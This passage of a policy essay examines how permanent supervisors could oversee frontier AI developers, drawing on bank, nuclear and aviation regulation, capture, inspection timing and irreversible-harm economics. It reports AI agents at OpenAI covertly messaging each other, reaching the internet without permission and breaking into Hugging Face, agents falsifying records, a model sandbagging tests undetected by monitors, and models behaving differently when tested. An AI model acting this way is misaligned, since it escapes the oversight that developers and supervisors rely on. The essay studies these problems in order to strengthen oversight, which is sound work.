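Two other rules at the bank worked somewhat like triggers, but both left room for judgement. A failing grade was supposed to lead to enforcement, but supervisors chose when to give the grade, and they postponed it. The 30-day liquidity rule depended on the bank's own model. In October 2022 the bank changed the model's assumptions, which reduced its apparent need for cash by about $13 billion. Supervisors knew about the change and planned to examine it the following year.

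Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this limit on their proposal, writing that "Rules do not eliminate discretion; they relocate it". How much discretion remains depends on what the trigger measures. Computing power is fairly easy to count, but capability is much harder to measure, as METR's two estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show. If the law required a stop at a time horizon of 100 hours, whoever chose how to count cheating would have decided whether to stop the model, because its estimated time horizon was far below that limit with cheating counted as failure and far above it with cheating counted as success.

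Triggers are more useful when they depend on a fact that is hard to dispute, such as a missed deadline. A law could bar a developer from releasing its next model while an urgent finding is overdue, unless a named official signs a written waiver. If the official did nothing, the release would stay blocked. The FAA has a similar rule for managers who accept a risk above its guideline. At Silicon Valley Bank, a 12-month limit on the liquidity findings would have forced a decision in November 2022, four months before the run. Supervisors could still avoid a confrontation by setting generous deadlines or closing findings too early, so someone outside the team would have to check both.

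## Keeping supervisors independent of the firms they watch

Supervisors sometimes set generous deadlines or close findings early because they have become too friendly with the company. This is regulatory capture, in which a regulator drifts toward serving the firms it oversees. Supervisors are particularly prone to it because they have wide discretion and work mostly in confidence, so outsiders rarely learn when they have been too lenient.

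### Two routes to capture

Material capture works through money. An examiner who hopes for a job at a bank may avoid upsetting it, and an agency can depend on a firm's fees. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which Congress abolished after the 2008 crisis, got its funding from fees on the institutions it supervised, and Washington Mutual alone supplied 12 to 15 percent of its revenue. Lenders could also choose a different regulator by changing their charter, as Countrywide did when it moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007.

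Cultural capture can happen without any reward to the regulator. In a 2013 book chapter describing it, the legal scholar James Kwak argues that regulators tend to adopt the views of people they identify with, look up to or know socially. An examiner can come to see a bank's problems as its managers do and sincerely believe that leniency is right. Conflict-of-interest rules won't catch this, because the examiner may have no conflict to declare.

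Working inside the firm makes cultural capture more likely. Resident examiners hear the managers' explanations every day and seldom meet the depositors or taxpayers who would bear a loss. They also need the staff's goodwill to hear about problems informally. Studies have found that banks took more risk after their supervisors moved farther away, but those studies did not cover resident examiners.

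### Deference at the New York Fed

In 2009 William Dudley, president of the New York Fed, asked Columbia finance professor David Beim to study systemic risk, as Beim (2014) later told the Senate. Beim interviewed New York Fed staff about what had gone wrong before the financial crisis. Some thought supervisors had been slower to find and follow up on problems because they had shown banks "excessive deference". According to Bloomberg News, Beim's report found that in-house examiners relied on good relationships with bankers and often believed that avoiding confrontation would help them get information.

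One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officers, who Beim thought were embarrassed, asked him to take the remark out, but he refused (PropertyCasualty360, 2014).

The report is evidence of what supervisors believed about their own work soon after a disaster that had made everyone look bad. It doesn't measure how often deference changed a decision. Still, the supervisors were criticising their own institution to a consultant it had hired, and they had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

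### Seven hundred complaints at Wells Fargo

Under pressure to meet sales targets, Wells Fargo employees opened as many as 2 million accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank paid $185 million in penalties in September 2016, according to Fox Business' *Bank Regulator Rips Its Own Supervision of Wells Fargo Sales Practices*. A standing OCC team supervised the bank throughout.

According to the OCC's *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017), examiners at a meeting on January 13, 2010 asked Carrie Tolstedt, the executive in charge of the branches, about 700 whistleblower complaints that employees were gaming their incentive plans. Tolstedt replied that there were so many mainly because the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, which it then investigated. The reviewers found no evidence that the examiners asked for an analysis or looked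 for the cause themselves. Since at least early 2010, the examiners had also received the same internal reports as the bank's board, in which violations of sales rules were the largest category of complaint.

OCC examiners at Wells Fargo planned a 66-day review of pay below executive level for July 2011, then replaced it with a 20-day review of how the bank's own auditors covered pay. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported on sales pressure at the bank. In January 2014, without having tested any of the allegations, the OCC told the bank that a high-level review had found nothing in its incentive programme that would encourage aggressive selling.

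A March 2010 finding required the bank to set up a company-wide system for managing complaints. The OCC closed the finding in October 2013, before the bank had fully corrected the fault, and moved the unresolved part into a broader finding. The fault remained in 2016, when it became part of a formal order.

Accepting Tolstedt's answer looks like deference, a possible sign of capture, but the OCC's review also describes too few staff, thin guidance on sales incentives and poor tracking of whistleblower cases. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities* (2021) likewise concluded that the OCC could have identified the problem sooner. Capture is hard to prove partly because an overworked examiner may write the same letter as a captured one.

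### Records that would reveal capture

GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (GAO-19-69, 2019) examined the risk of capture at the OCC and found some sensible safeguards. The OCC had formally declared capture a risk to the whole agency, moved lead examiners to a different bank every five years, had other staff review findings before they went to the bank, and checked employees' financial disclosures.

But the OCC did not require examiners or managers to record important conversations with bankers, even those that might affect whether it took action. Its policy was to delete drafts of supervisory documents, so a later reviewer could not compare a draft with the final letter to see whether someone had softened it. It also had no policy of checking its data on conflicts of interest when it chose an examination team. GAO made nine recommendations. It was reviewing the safeguards, so its report does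 not establish that banks had captured the OCC.

GAO found a similar gap at another bank regulator, the FDIC. According to RegReport's *Report outlines risks of ‘regulatory capture’* (2020), the FDIC had no process for asking departing examiners where they were going to work, so it could not easily tell whose past examinations should be reviewed again.

### Do future jobs and fees buy leniency?

David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi studied a large sample of regulators' published CVs in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014). They found that more people left banking regulation for private jobs, and more joined it, when enforcement was intense. If examiners went easy on banks to win jobs there, more of them should move to the private sector when enforcement is lax. The results fit a different explanation, in which banks hire former regulators because they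 understand the rules, and tough enforcement makes that knowledge more valuable.

This is reassuring about the typical job move, though a few examiners could have traded leniency for a job without changing the average much. The explanation also suggests another bad incentive, since regulators might favour complicated rules that make their expertise worth more. Job records cannot show whether an examiner who stayed had come to think like a banker.

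The evidence on fees is more worrying. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with a high potential to pollute had to choose and pay a private auditor, who reported their emissions to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with 473 of these plants. The researchers kept the usual system for about half of the plants. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent independent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to their accuracy.

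Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements put the figure at 59 percent. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters improved. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference was not due only to some auditors being more honest than others.

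The experiment is strong evidence that who pays the auditors matters, but the researchers changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much pooled payment would achieve without the repeat measurements. The auditors also made short visits, which gave them little time to adopt the plants' outlook. A resident examiner would have more time to adopt a company's outlook, and pooled payment would do less to prevent that.

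### Remedies and the knowledge they cost

Wills lists most of the usual remedies in his proposal for AI supervision. Nearly all of them put more distance between supervisors and the firm, so the supervisors tend to know less about it.

| Remedy | Intended benefit | Knowledge it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Breaks personal ties | The new supervisor has to learn the firm again |
| Cooling-off period before joining the firm | Makes lenience less rewarding | Specialists may refuse the job |
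| Work off site | Reduces daily contact | Fewer early hints from conversation |
| Peer review | Brings in people with no ties to the firm | Reviewers know less about the firm and may overrule those who know more |
| Overlapping agencies | The firm has to win over more than one | Each agency may hold only part of the evidence |
| Pooled funding | The firm cannot reward or punish with fees | Little, unless the pool also assigns supervisors new to the firm |

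Rotation can slow supervision, as it did when a new team took over at Silicon Valley Bank. An agency can reduce the delay by replacing a few people at a time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally lets resident inspectors stay at a plant for up to seven years, so they have more time to learn it than the OCC's lead examiners have to learn a bank.

US cooling-off rules are mild. A senior examiner at a bank must wait one year before working for that bank but can join a competitor immediately. Wills would require a wait of several years. The OCC once planned to move its examiners out of the largest banks' offices, but Comptroller Joseph Otting dropped the plan as impractical, according to American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*.

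Peer review can lead supervisors to defer to their colleagues. New York Fed staff told Beim that the search for consensus there tended to weaken findings. Reviewers should therefore have to record what they changed and why.

The evidence for overlapping agencies is better. Many state-chartered US banks alternate between federal and state examiners on a fixed schedule. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues compared the two in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) and found that federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often. State examiners seemed to be more lenient partly because they were concerned about the local economy, and the study found no sign that hopes of a bank job explained it. National AI supervisors might be lenient for a similar reason toward a company their government considers essential to competing with China.

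### A small field of evaluators

These remedies require a supply of replacements. Only a few organisations can examine a frontier model in depth, and their staff often come from AI companies or later join them. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and has said that she sold her shares in it to avoid a real or apparent conflict of interest. Shares are easy enough to sell, but selling them does not remove old friendships or a shared view of which risks matter.

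*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditors and AI companies in either direction, compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. The paper's contributors include employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which now assess OpenAI. These contributors have rare expertise in the work, but they are also helping to write rules that would apply to their own employers.

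A strict cooling-off rule would shrink this field further. A shorter ban on assessing one's former employer, combined with public disclosure, would exclude fewer people. Governments would also have to pay much more than usual, since a frontier company can outbid them for almost anyone. A company can also try to buy the evaluator. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined.

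Payment is easier to fix. Anthropic's direct payments to Accenture resemble the old system in Gujarat. Free computing credits, or free access to models, which METR had at Anthropic, are less likely than a salary to sway an evaluator's conclusions. But an evaluator can come to rely on them for all its research, and the company can withdraw them. A pool funded by all the developers could pay for staff and computing. A law could instead entitle evaluators to a set amount of computing, whatever they conclude.

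The pool should also pay for repeat checks, as in Gujarat. A second team could rerun a sample of tests on the same checkpoint or read the same logs. This would work well for test scores but less well for judgements about catastrophic risk, because there is no measurement to check those judgements against.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Close ties between evaluators and a company's staff can also alarm the company. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

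Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for it. The third, Jasmine Wang, managed safety programmes. The investigation was already contentious, and in September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) had written to OpenAI about reports that the company may have limited the independent audit.

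OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct by all three but gave no specifics, and that it did not link the dismissals to METR or the break-in.

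The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that the company was still writing its policies during the investigation and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood at the time. Balesni, who was working with other companies on keeping models monitorable, says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

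Wang's case concerned an executive's email. She says OpenAI gave her access to it for recruiting and failed to remove that access when she asked. She also says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information about a new model to the press.

Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a rule in good faith while the rules are changing. Outsiders cannot tell whether that happened without seeing the policies and the messages. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. OpenAI continued working with METR, but on narrower terms than Altman had promised.

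Even if OpenAI was right, its remaining staff have reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator. The letter calls on OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help whichever account is correct. A government supervisor could offer stronger protection. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.7, bars nuclear plants from punishing employees for giving safety information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An AI law could protect developers' staff in the same way and require the supervisor to keep trade secrets confidential.

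## Whether constant presence overcomes the short review window

Supervisors who stay independent and can talk freely with staff still need enough time to examine a model. Being at the company all year lets them do some of their work, but not all of it, outside the few days or weeks between a finished model and its release. How much this helps depends on what they can do before the final model exists and on whether they notice what matters.

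### Work that can start early

Outside reviewers spend part of a short review agreeing contracts, obtaining accounts and computers, and learning how the company's systems fit together. A permanent team does most of this only once. Reviewers who don't know the systems well can miss faults. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR thought one fault in Anthropic's monitoring would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

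Supervisors can also test a company's monitoring and its restrictions on internal agents at any time, because these exist whether or not a new model is nearly ready. They would have to repeat the tests often, since developers keep changing both.

Supervisors can do their most useful early work during training. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) points out that testing a finished model delays its release, whereas outsiders can examine training as it happens without causing delays.

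An early checkpoint may also reveal something that the final model hides. Apollo is mainly worried about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. To escape detection, a scheming model would have to both misbehave only when nobody could catch it and reason in ways too obscure for people to interpret. An earlier checkpoint might not yet meet both conditions. If the developer repeatedly responds to alarming reasoning by training the model on nicer-looking examples, the model may learn to look well-behaved without becoming so. Testing the final model cannot show how often the developer did this.

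Apollo is "very uncertain" whether scheming is easier to find during training, and it had an interest in the answer because it planned to do such assessments itself. Still, the policy writer Anton Leicht reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He wants evaluators to oversee the company as well as each model, because the most important decisions, such as how to set up a training run, may come long before release.

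| Task | Before the model is finished | Once it is finished |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts, accounts and security checks | Nearly all | Only changes to the terms |
| Learning the company's systems | Most | Whatever is new for this model |
| Training data and the developer's repairs | Most | The last stages of training |
| Monitoring and restrictions on agents | Tests with existing models | Tests of whether the new model can get around them |
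| Dangerous abilities | Early warnings from checkpoints | The measurements that count for release |
| Protection against misuse | Trial versions | Attacks on the version customers will use |

Good results from an early checkpoint are also less useful than bad ones. Reviewers can use a bad result to decide what to look for later, but a good result may be out of date after the next round of training.

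A permanent team would also still be there to retest a model after release. UK AISI, the British government's testing body, suggests doing this after significant changes, such as connecting the model to web search, and after outside research that lets users get more out of it.

### Ten reviewers over 120 days

Suppose a company releases a model every 120 days and gives ten reviewers the last 30 days before each release. Each reviewer has about 21 working days, or 210 in total for the group. If the same ten people stayed for the whole cycle, each would have about 86 working days, or 860 in total.

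That is four times as much, but the final model is still available for only 21 of the 86 days. If visiting reviewers need six days to set up, they have 15 left for testing. A permanent team could use all 21, a gain of 40 percent. The gain is larger when the window is shorter. METR had ten working days for Claude Opus 5.5. With the same six-day setup, visiting reviewers would have four days left in that window, and a permanent team would have two and a half times as long.

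The other 65 days are useful for building tests, such as the experiments that Apollo had no time to develop for Claude Opus 4.6. But nobody knows exactly which tests a new model will require. If the model is much better than expected at some task, the prepared tests may be too easy.

Constant presence also keeps scarce reviewers from working at other companies. In the same 120 days, the ten reviewers could have carried out 30-day reviews at four companies, provided the releases did not overlap. Whether they should spend all their time at one company depends on how much of the danger arises outside the review window.

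More review time does little to help if a model detects tests and behaves more safely during them, a danger that Apollo Research (2026) describes. Running the same tests for another 65 days would give the same misleading result. Reviewers would need different evidence, such as data on the model's inner workings or records of real use, which a company can show them more safely on its own premises.

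### How long a fault goes unnoticed

Outside the review window, constant presence should help mainly by shortening the detection delay, which is the time between when a dangerous condition starts and when someone able to act recognizes it. A simple calculation shows when to expect this benefit.

If reviewers come every *T* days and always find an existing fault, a fault that starts at a random time goes undetected for an average of *T*/2 days. If supervisors are always present and have a chance *p* of noticing the fault each day, the average is about 1/*p* days. Reviews every 120 days therefore give an average delay of 60 days, compared with 50 days for constant presence with a 2 percent daily chance of detection.

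| Arrangement | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Review every 120 days, always finds the fault | 60 days |
| Review every 120 days, finds the fault half the time | 180 days |
| Constant presence, 1 percent chance per day | 100 days |
| Constant presence, 2 percent chance per day | 50 days |
| Constant presence, 10 percent chance per day | 10 days |
| Reliable review every 120 days plus a 2 percent chance per day | 31 days |

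Constant presence alone therefore helps little if supervisors pay little attention. If their daily chance of detecting a given fault is below about 1.7 percent, they would do worse on average than a reliable review every 120 days. Even at 2 percent, about 9 percent of faults would still be undetected after 120 days, by which time a reliable review would have found them all. This is a reason to keep some scheduled reviews, and combining the two methods, as in the last row, does much better than using either alone.

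Real reviews miss some faults, which strengthens the case for constant presence. If each review has a 50% chance of finding the fault, finding it takes two reviews on average, and the delay rises to 180 days.

However, the calculation also assumes that supervisors are equally likely to notice every fault. Suppose instead that half of the faults are familiar, and that supervisors have a 4 percent daily chance of noticing each of these but only a 0.1 percent chance of noticing each unfamiliar one. The average daily chance is still about 2 percent, but the average delay is more than 500 days, because unfamiliar faults take an average of 1,000 days to find. Doubling the chance for familiar faults would shorten the average delay by about six days. Raising the chance for unfamiliar ones to 1 percent would bring it down to about 63 days. The FAA's inspectors at Boeing kept auditing the processes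 they already knew, so they were adding attention where it helped least.

### Surprise inspections and scheduled ones

Supervisors also have to decide when to look closely. Economists have studied whether inspections should follow a schedule or come as a surprise.

Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, model a firm whose quality can rise or fall at any time. The firm's hidden effort makes high quality more likely, and the firm earns more when the public believes quality is high. A regulator can pay for an inspection, which reveals the firm's quality to everyone. The regulator wants the firm to keep making an effort, and may also value the information for its own decisions.

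If the main concern is the firm's effort, inspections should be random and equally likely at every moment, however recently the last one took place. A firm that knows the date can clean up just beforehand and relax afterwards. Inspections should follow a schedule when the main concern is information, because a regulator learns little by looking again the day after an inspection and does better to wait until its knowledge is out of date.

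When both matter, the best policy can combine them. The regulator leaves each firm alone for a fixed period after an inspection, then inspects some firms immediately and the others at random times. The balance shifts towards random timing when inspections are expensive, when effort is a heavy burden on the firm, or when quality changes quickly.

At an AI developer, this suggests surprise checks on anything staff could tidy up beforehand, such as whether they follow the rules on what internal agents may access. Tests of what a new model can do mainly provide information, so they could follow a schedule tied to checkpoints. Constant presence helps most with the surprise checks. Charnock and colleagues note that unannounced reviews are difficult for outsiders, who may need vetting, company laptops and escorts before they can begin, but a permanent team already has these.

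A small team might also concentrate its effort. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that short, random periods of intense policing can be part of the best strategy, and finds support for this in Belgian data on speeding. Supervisors could similarly pick random weeks to examine one group of agents closely, instead of glancing at all of them every day.

Surprise inspections may have a drawback if the supervisor also depends on companies to report their own failures. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, find that scheduled inspections produce the most compliance in that case. The regulator suspends inspections while a firm admits to being in breach, which gives firms a reason to disclose breaches.

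These models cover the timing of inspections, not their quality. Varas and colleagues assume that each inspection reveals the truth. If an AI supervisor's test cannot detect a problem, changing the date of the test will not help. Random timing also works on people who fear being caught, but an AI model that recognises tests could do so on any date.

### What OpenAI's staff saw in May

The Hugging Face break-in is a good test of constant presence because OpenAI's employees were there throughout, with more access than any supervisor is likely to get. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the account of the June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

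| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first known message for other agents |
| May 26 | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An internal team notices an agent using the messages and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the evaluation can continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage |
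| July 8 | Agents regain internet access and start exchanging messages again |
| July 11 and 12 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems and extend their access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly reports a break-in |
| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the evaluations |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

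A pre-release review would probably have missed all this, because OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible. That supports the case for having someone inside the company.

But the insiders took about eight weeks to understand what the first signs meant. The people who led the response on July 5 did not know about the agents' messages, although another team had seen some of them in May. As at Davis-Besse, the organisation had the information but nobody put it together. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

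A supervisor might have done better by asking for a written reason when staff let the evaluation continue on June 27, which might have led someone to look up earlier incidents. It could also have asked which activities OpenAI was not monitoring. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1 percent of its internal agent traffic lacked monitoring, yet the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on these cybersecurity evaluations. A supervisor could have found that gap without recognising an early sign of a break-in.

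However, a supervisor reading the same alert in June would have known less about the systems than the on-call staff did. The incident shows that full access, even with people always on duty, can leave a delay as long as the average wait for a review held every 120 days, but one incident is not enough to establish how often supervisors would succeed where employees failed.

### Review debt

Understanding may take even longer if AI speeds up the development of new models. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish two "clocks" for each new generation. One records the time from the start of training until the model was ready for release. The other records how long an independent team with full access took to complete a review whose contents it had defined in advance.

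The comparison is meant to reveal "review debt", which builds up when a developer trains or releases a new generation before anyone has properly assessed important questions about the previous one. Each developer would therefore also publish a rule stating what must be complete before its next major step. The two figures don't measure safety, because the length of a review doesn't determine its quality. A review also doesn't have to be faster than training.

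Suppose a fixed team has 40 questions to answer about each model and can answer one every three days. With a new model every 120 days, the team just keeps up. If the company shortens the cycle to 60 days, the team answers only 20 questions per model, and after a year it is about 120 behind. That change is plausible, given METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Faster improvement might instead mean bigger changes in each model, but that would probably lead to more questions too.

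Some unanswered questions about a model stop mattering when the company retires it, unless the model wrote code for its successor or graded that successor during training. In those cases, any fault may have passed to the new model. A supervisor would need to keep a record of unanswered questions and check which ones still matter.

Developers could manipulate the clocks by claiming that training started late or by defining the review narrowly. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the supervisor keep both clocks and the original records. A published rule would not stop a company from moving ahead unless a contract or law made it binding.

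### When supervisors use AI too

Supervisors can also use AI to work faster. Software can read far more logs than people can and search a whole year of them for one strange event. If AI doubled the speed of both development and supervision, the team in the example would keep up again.

In the investigation by METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, the AI-assisted analysis of about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million messages between agents cost roughly $400,000 in API credits, according to Charnock and colleagues. An agency could afford this for a serious incident, but doing it every week at several companies would take a large computing budget or free access to the developers' models.

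People also have to check what the software finds. Suppose a company's agents produce a million records a week and the software flags one in 1,000. If a person needs ten minutes to check each flag, checking them all takes about 167 hours, or a full week for four people. If the agents produce twice as many records, the checking occupies eight members of a ten-person team. Less sensitive software would save time but miss more.

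The records may also be incomplete or false. The transcripts at OpenAI were missing about 10 percent of the agents' activity, and agents had used methods of falsifying records in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts that investigators reviewed. Better software may detect some falsified records, but it cannot read records that are missing.

Supervisors would also have to choose whose AI to use. The developer's newest internal model may be the only one capable of checking the work of the company's agents, but it could share their faults. Charnock and colleagues mention the risk that models used as graders might help a model being trained hide its misalignment. A model from another developer would be more independent, but it might be weaker, and the company would not want its confidential logs on a competitor's computers. Supervisors could reduce both problems by running several models on secure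 machines and inserting known faults to see which each model catches.

Even constant supervision may not be enough against a capable model that is trying to hide something. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when prompted, could deliberately do badly on tests without alerting monitors designed to catch that behavior. Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a statement from a UN panel of 40 experts, warns that the problem is "not only a question of speed". Today's safeguards may fail once agents understand them well enough to plan around them.

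### How much of the problem is left

Constant presence solves the part of the short-window problem that comes from reviewers starting late. They do not have to spend a ten-day window getting passwords and learning how the company works. They can also examine training and internal models that a pre-release review would never cover. These benefits are substantial, particularly where companies now allow only a week or two for review.

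When supervisors are present all year, much of the remaining difficulty is limited attention rather than limited time. They have to choose among far more material, and they may see a warning without understanding it. Adding people will help only if some of them examine unfamiliar subjects and someone is responsible for connecting what they find.

The final model still arrives shortly before release. Supervisors can prepare for it, but they cannot test it before it exists, and their presence does not give them a right to more time. If their tests take 40 days and the company allows 30, they will either leave some tests unfinished or need the power to delay the release.

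## Whether supervision can prevent catastrophes that cannot be undone

The power to delay a release matters most when nobody could reverse the harm afterwards. Aviation regulators improve by studying accidents, and bank supervisors by studying failed banks. Some AI accidents might leave nobody able to use the lesson. The objection to relying on supervision in such cases runs as follows:

1. Supervisors learn what is dangerous mainly from things that go wrong.
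2. Some harms from AI would be so large or permanent that there could be no second case to handle better.
3. For those harms, supervisors would learn too late.

The second premise goes back to *Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which discusses disasters that would end intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. People usually manage danger by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it. Bostrom calls this approach "unworkable" for existential risks, which require foresight and a willingness to pay for prevention. Before the first atomic bomb test, for example, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists had to settle the question by calculation because an experiment would not have been safe.

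The first premise is only partly true. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors look for weak controls before anything goes wrong, and an AI supervisor could get a company to fix weak monitoring before any agent exploited it. But past events strongly influence what supervisors look for. The inspectors at Davis-Besse saw rust but did not recognise the danger, so the premise is most convincing for unfamiliar risks.

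### The case for trial and error

Learning from disasters has often worked. In 1937 a US company sold a liquid medicine without testing whether it was toxic. The medicine contained a poison, and more than 100 people died before officials recovered the remaining stock. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence that new drugs were safe before selling them. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of AI models, uses this story to argue for acting before a comparable disaster with AI.

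The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky drew nearly the opposite lesson from the history of technology, arguing that societies become safer by taking many small risks and correcting their mistakes. In *Risk and Safety*, Wildavsky and Wildavsky contrast anticipation, which means preventing harm, with resilience, the ability to learn from harm and recover. Anticipation requires people to know what will go wrong, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making things worse, and they often cannot know this much. Resilience relies on general resources such as wealth and knowledge, which also help with problems nobody predicted.

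Wildavsky's argument fits AI in one respect, because developers cannot reliably predict what their next models will do. It is also a reason to prefer supervisors who can respond to surprises over a fixed list of tests. Delaying a model's release also delays its benefits, such as help in finding new medicines.

But trial and error depends on the errors staying small. Wildavsky held that a whole system is safe because its parts take risks and sometimes fail, as when a company goes bankrupt and its competitors learn from it. Short (1990), reviewing Wildavsky's main book on the subject in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, points out that backup parts help only if one failure does not cause the others. Short also credits much of the improvement in public health to scientific monitoring, some of which might not have happened without active governments. An error may also harm people who gain nothing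 from the experiment.

Wildavsky accepted an exception for catastrophes. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) conclude that if the slightest error could spread through the whole system, people would have to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. Wildavsky did not think nuclear power had reached that point. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter written four days after the accident at Three Mile Island, he denied that the accident had refuted him. The reactor was ruined, but the industry survived and regulators put more inspectors at plants. His disagreement with Bostrom is therefore mostly about which dangers people could not recover from.

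### What waiting is worth

When a step cannot be undone, waiting can be valuable even if the step is probably safe. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced this idea to the economics of developing natural areas. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) restates it using a model with two periods and an uncertain future benefit.

Here is their model with invented numbers. Publishing an AI model's weights would bring a benefit of 10 this year. After that, there is a 90 percent chance of a further benefit of 100 and a 10 percent chance of permanent harm worth 200. A year of study would reveal which of the two would happen.

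| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 + 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 | 80 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then publish | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 | 70 |
| Wait a year, learn the answer, publish only if safe | 0.9 × 100 | 90 |

Waiting is the best choice if people learn something in the meantime, and a mistake otherwise. Waiting with learning is worth 20 more than waiting without it. This difference is the quasi-option value, the benefit of being able to learn more before making an irreversible decision. If the first-year benefit were 30 instead of 10, the developer should publish at once despite the risk. Arrow and Fisher stressed that an irreversible action may still be worth taking.

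The result depends on being able to learn without publishing. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. Their example is biologists studying the medicinal plants in an area before anyone develops it. An oil company, by contrast, may have to drill to find out whether there is oil. If acting is the only way to learn, the case for taking at least a small step is stronger.

Supervisors can learn some things about an AI model before release by studying its training and testing it, so a delay is useful. They can learn other things only after people start using it, because they cannot fully predict how millions of people will do so. But a developer could first let a limited number of people use the model on the developer's own computers, where the developer can still withdraw it. If a small trial provides most of the information, there is little reason to publish the weights to learn the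 rest.

### How much warning is enough

For harm that follows some warning, supervisors have a race to win. They must detect the danger, decide what to do and reverse whatever is causing it before the harm becomes permanent. Call the total time this takes *D*. If the harm is equally likely to come on any day after the first warning, and comes after *m* days on average, the chance of stopping it is:

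**Chance of stopping the harm = e^(−D/m)**

| Average warning time | *D* = 1 day | *D* = 21 days | *D* = 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 99.7% | 94% | 85% |
| 60 days | 98% | 70% | 37% |
| 7 days | 87% | 5% | 0.02% |
| 1 day | 37% | practically zero | practically zero |

OpenAI began stopping the evaluations in July, 54 days after the first known unauthorised internet access in May. If the average warning were 60 days, a response that took 54 days would succeed about 41 percent of the time.

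Supervisors could shorten different parts of *D*. Suppose detection takes 20 days, the decision 30 and the reversal 10, and the warning averages 60 days. Detecting the danger immediately would raise the chance of success from 37 to 51 percent. Making the decision immediately as well would raise it to 85 percent. A supervisor who detects the danger immediately but has to wait for several offices to approve an order would lose much of the benefit.

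When warnings come only a day ahead, people may have no time to hold a meeting. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to stock exchanges, which automatically stop trading when prices reach a level set in advance. An AI company could similarly cut off any agent that reached a forbidden network. If the cutoff took an hour and the average warning were one day, the chance of success would be 96 percent. The cutoff would also interrupt some harmless work, so supervisors would need to stop staff from switching it off after a few false alarms.

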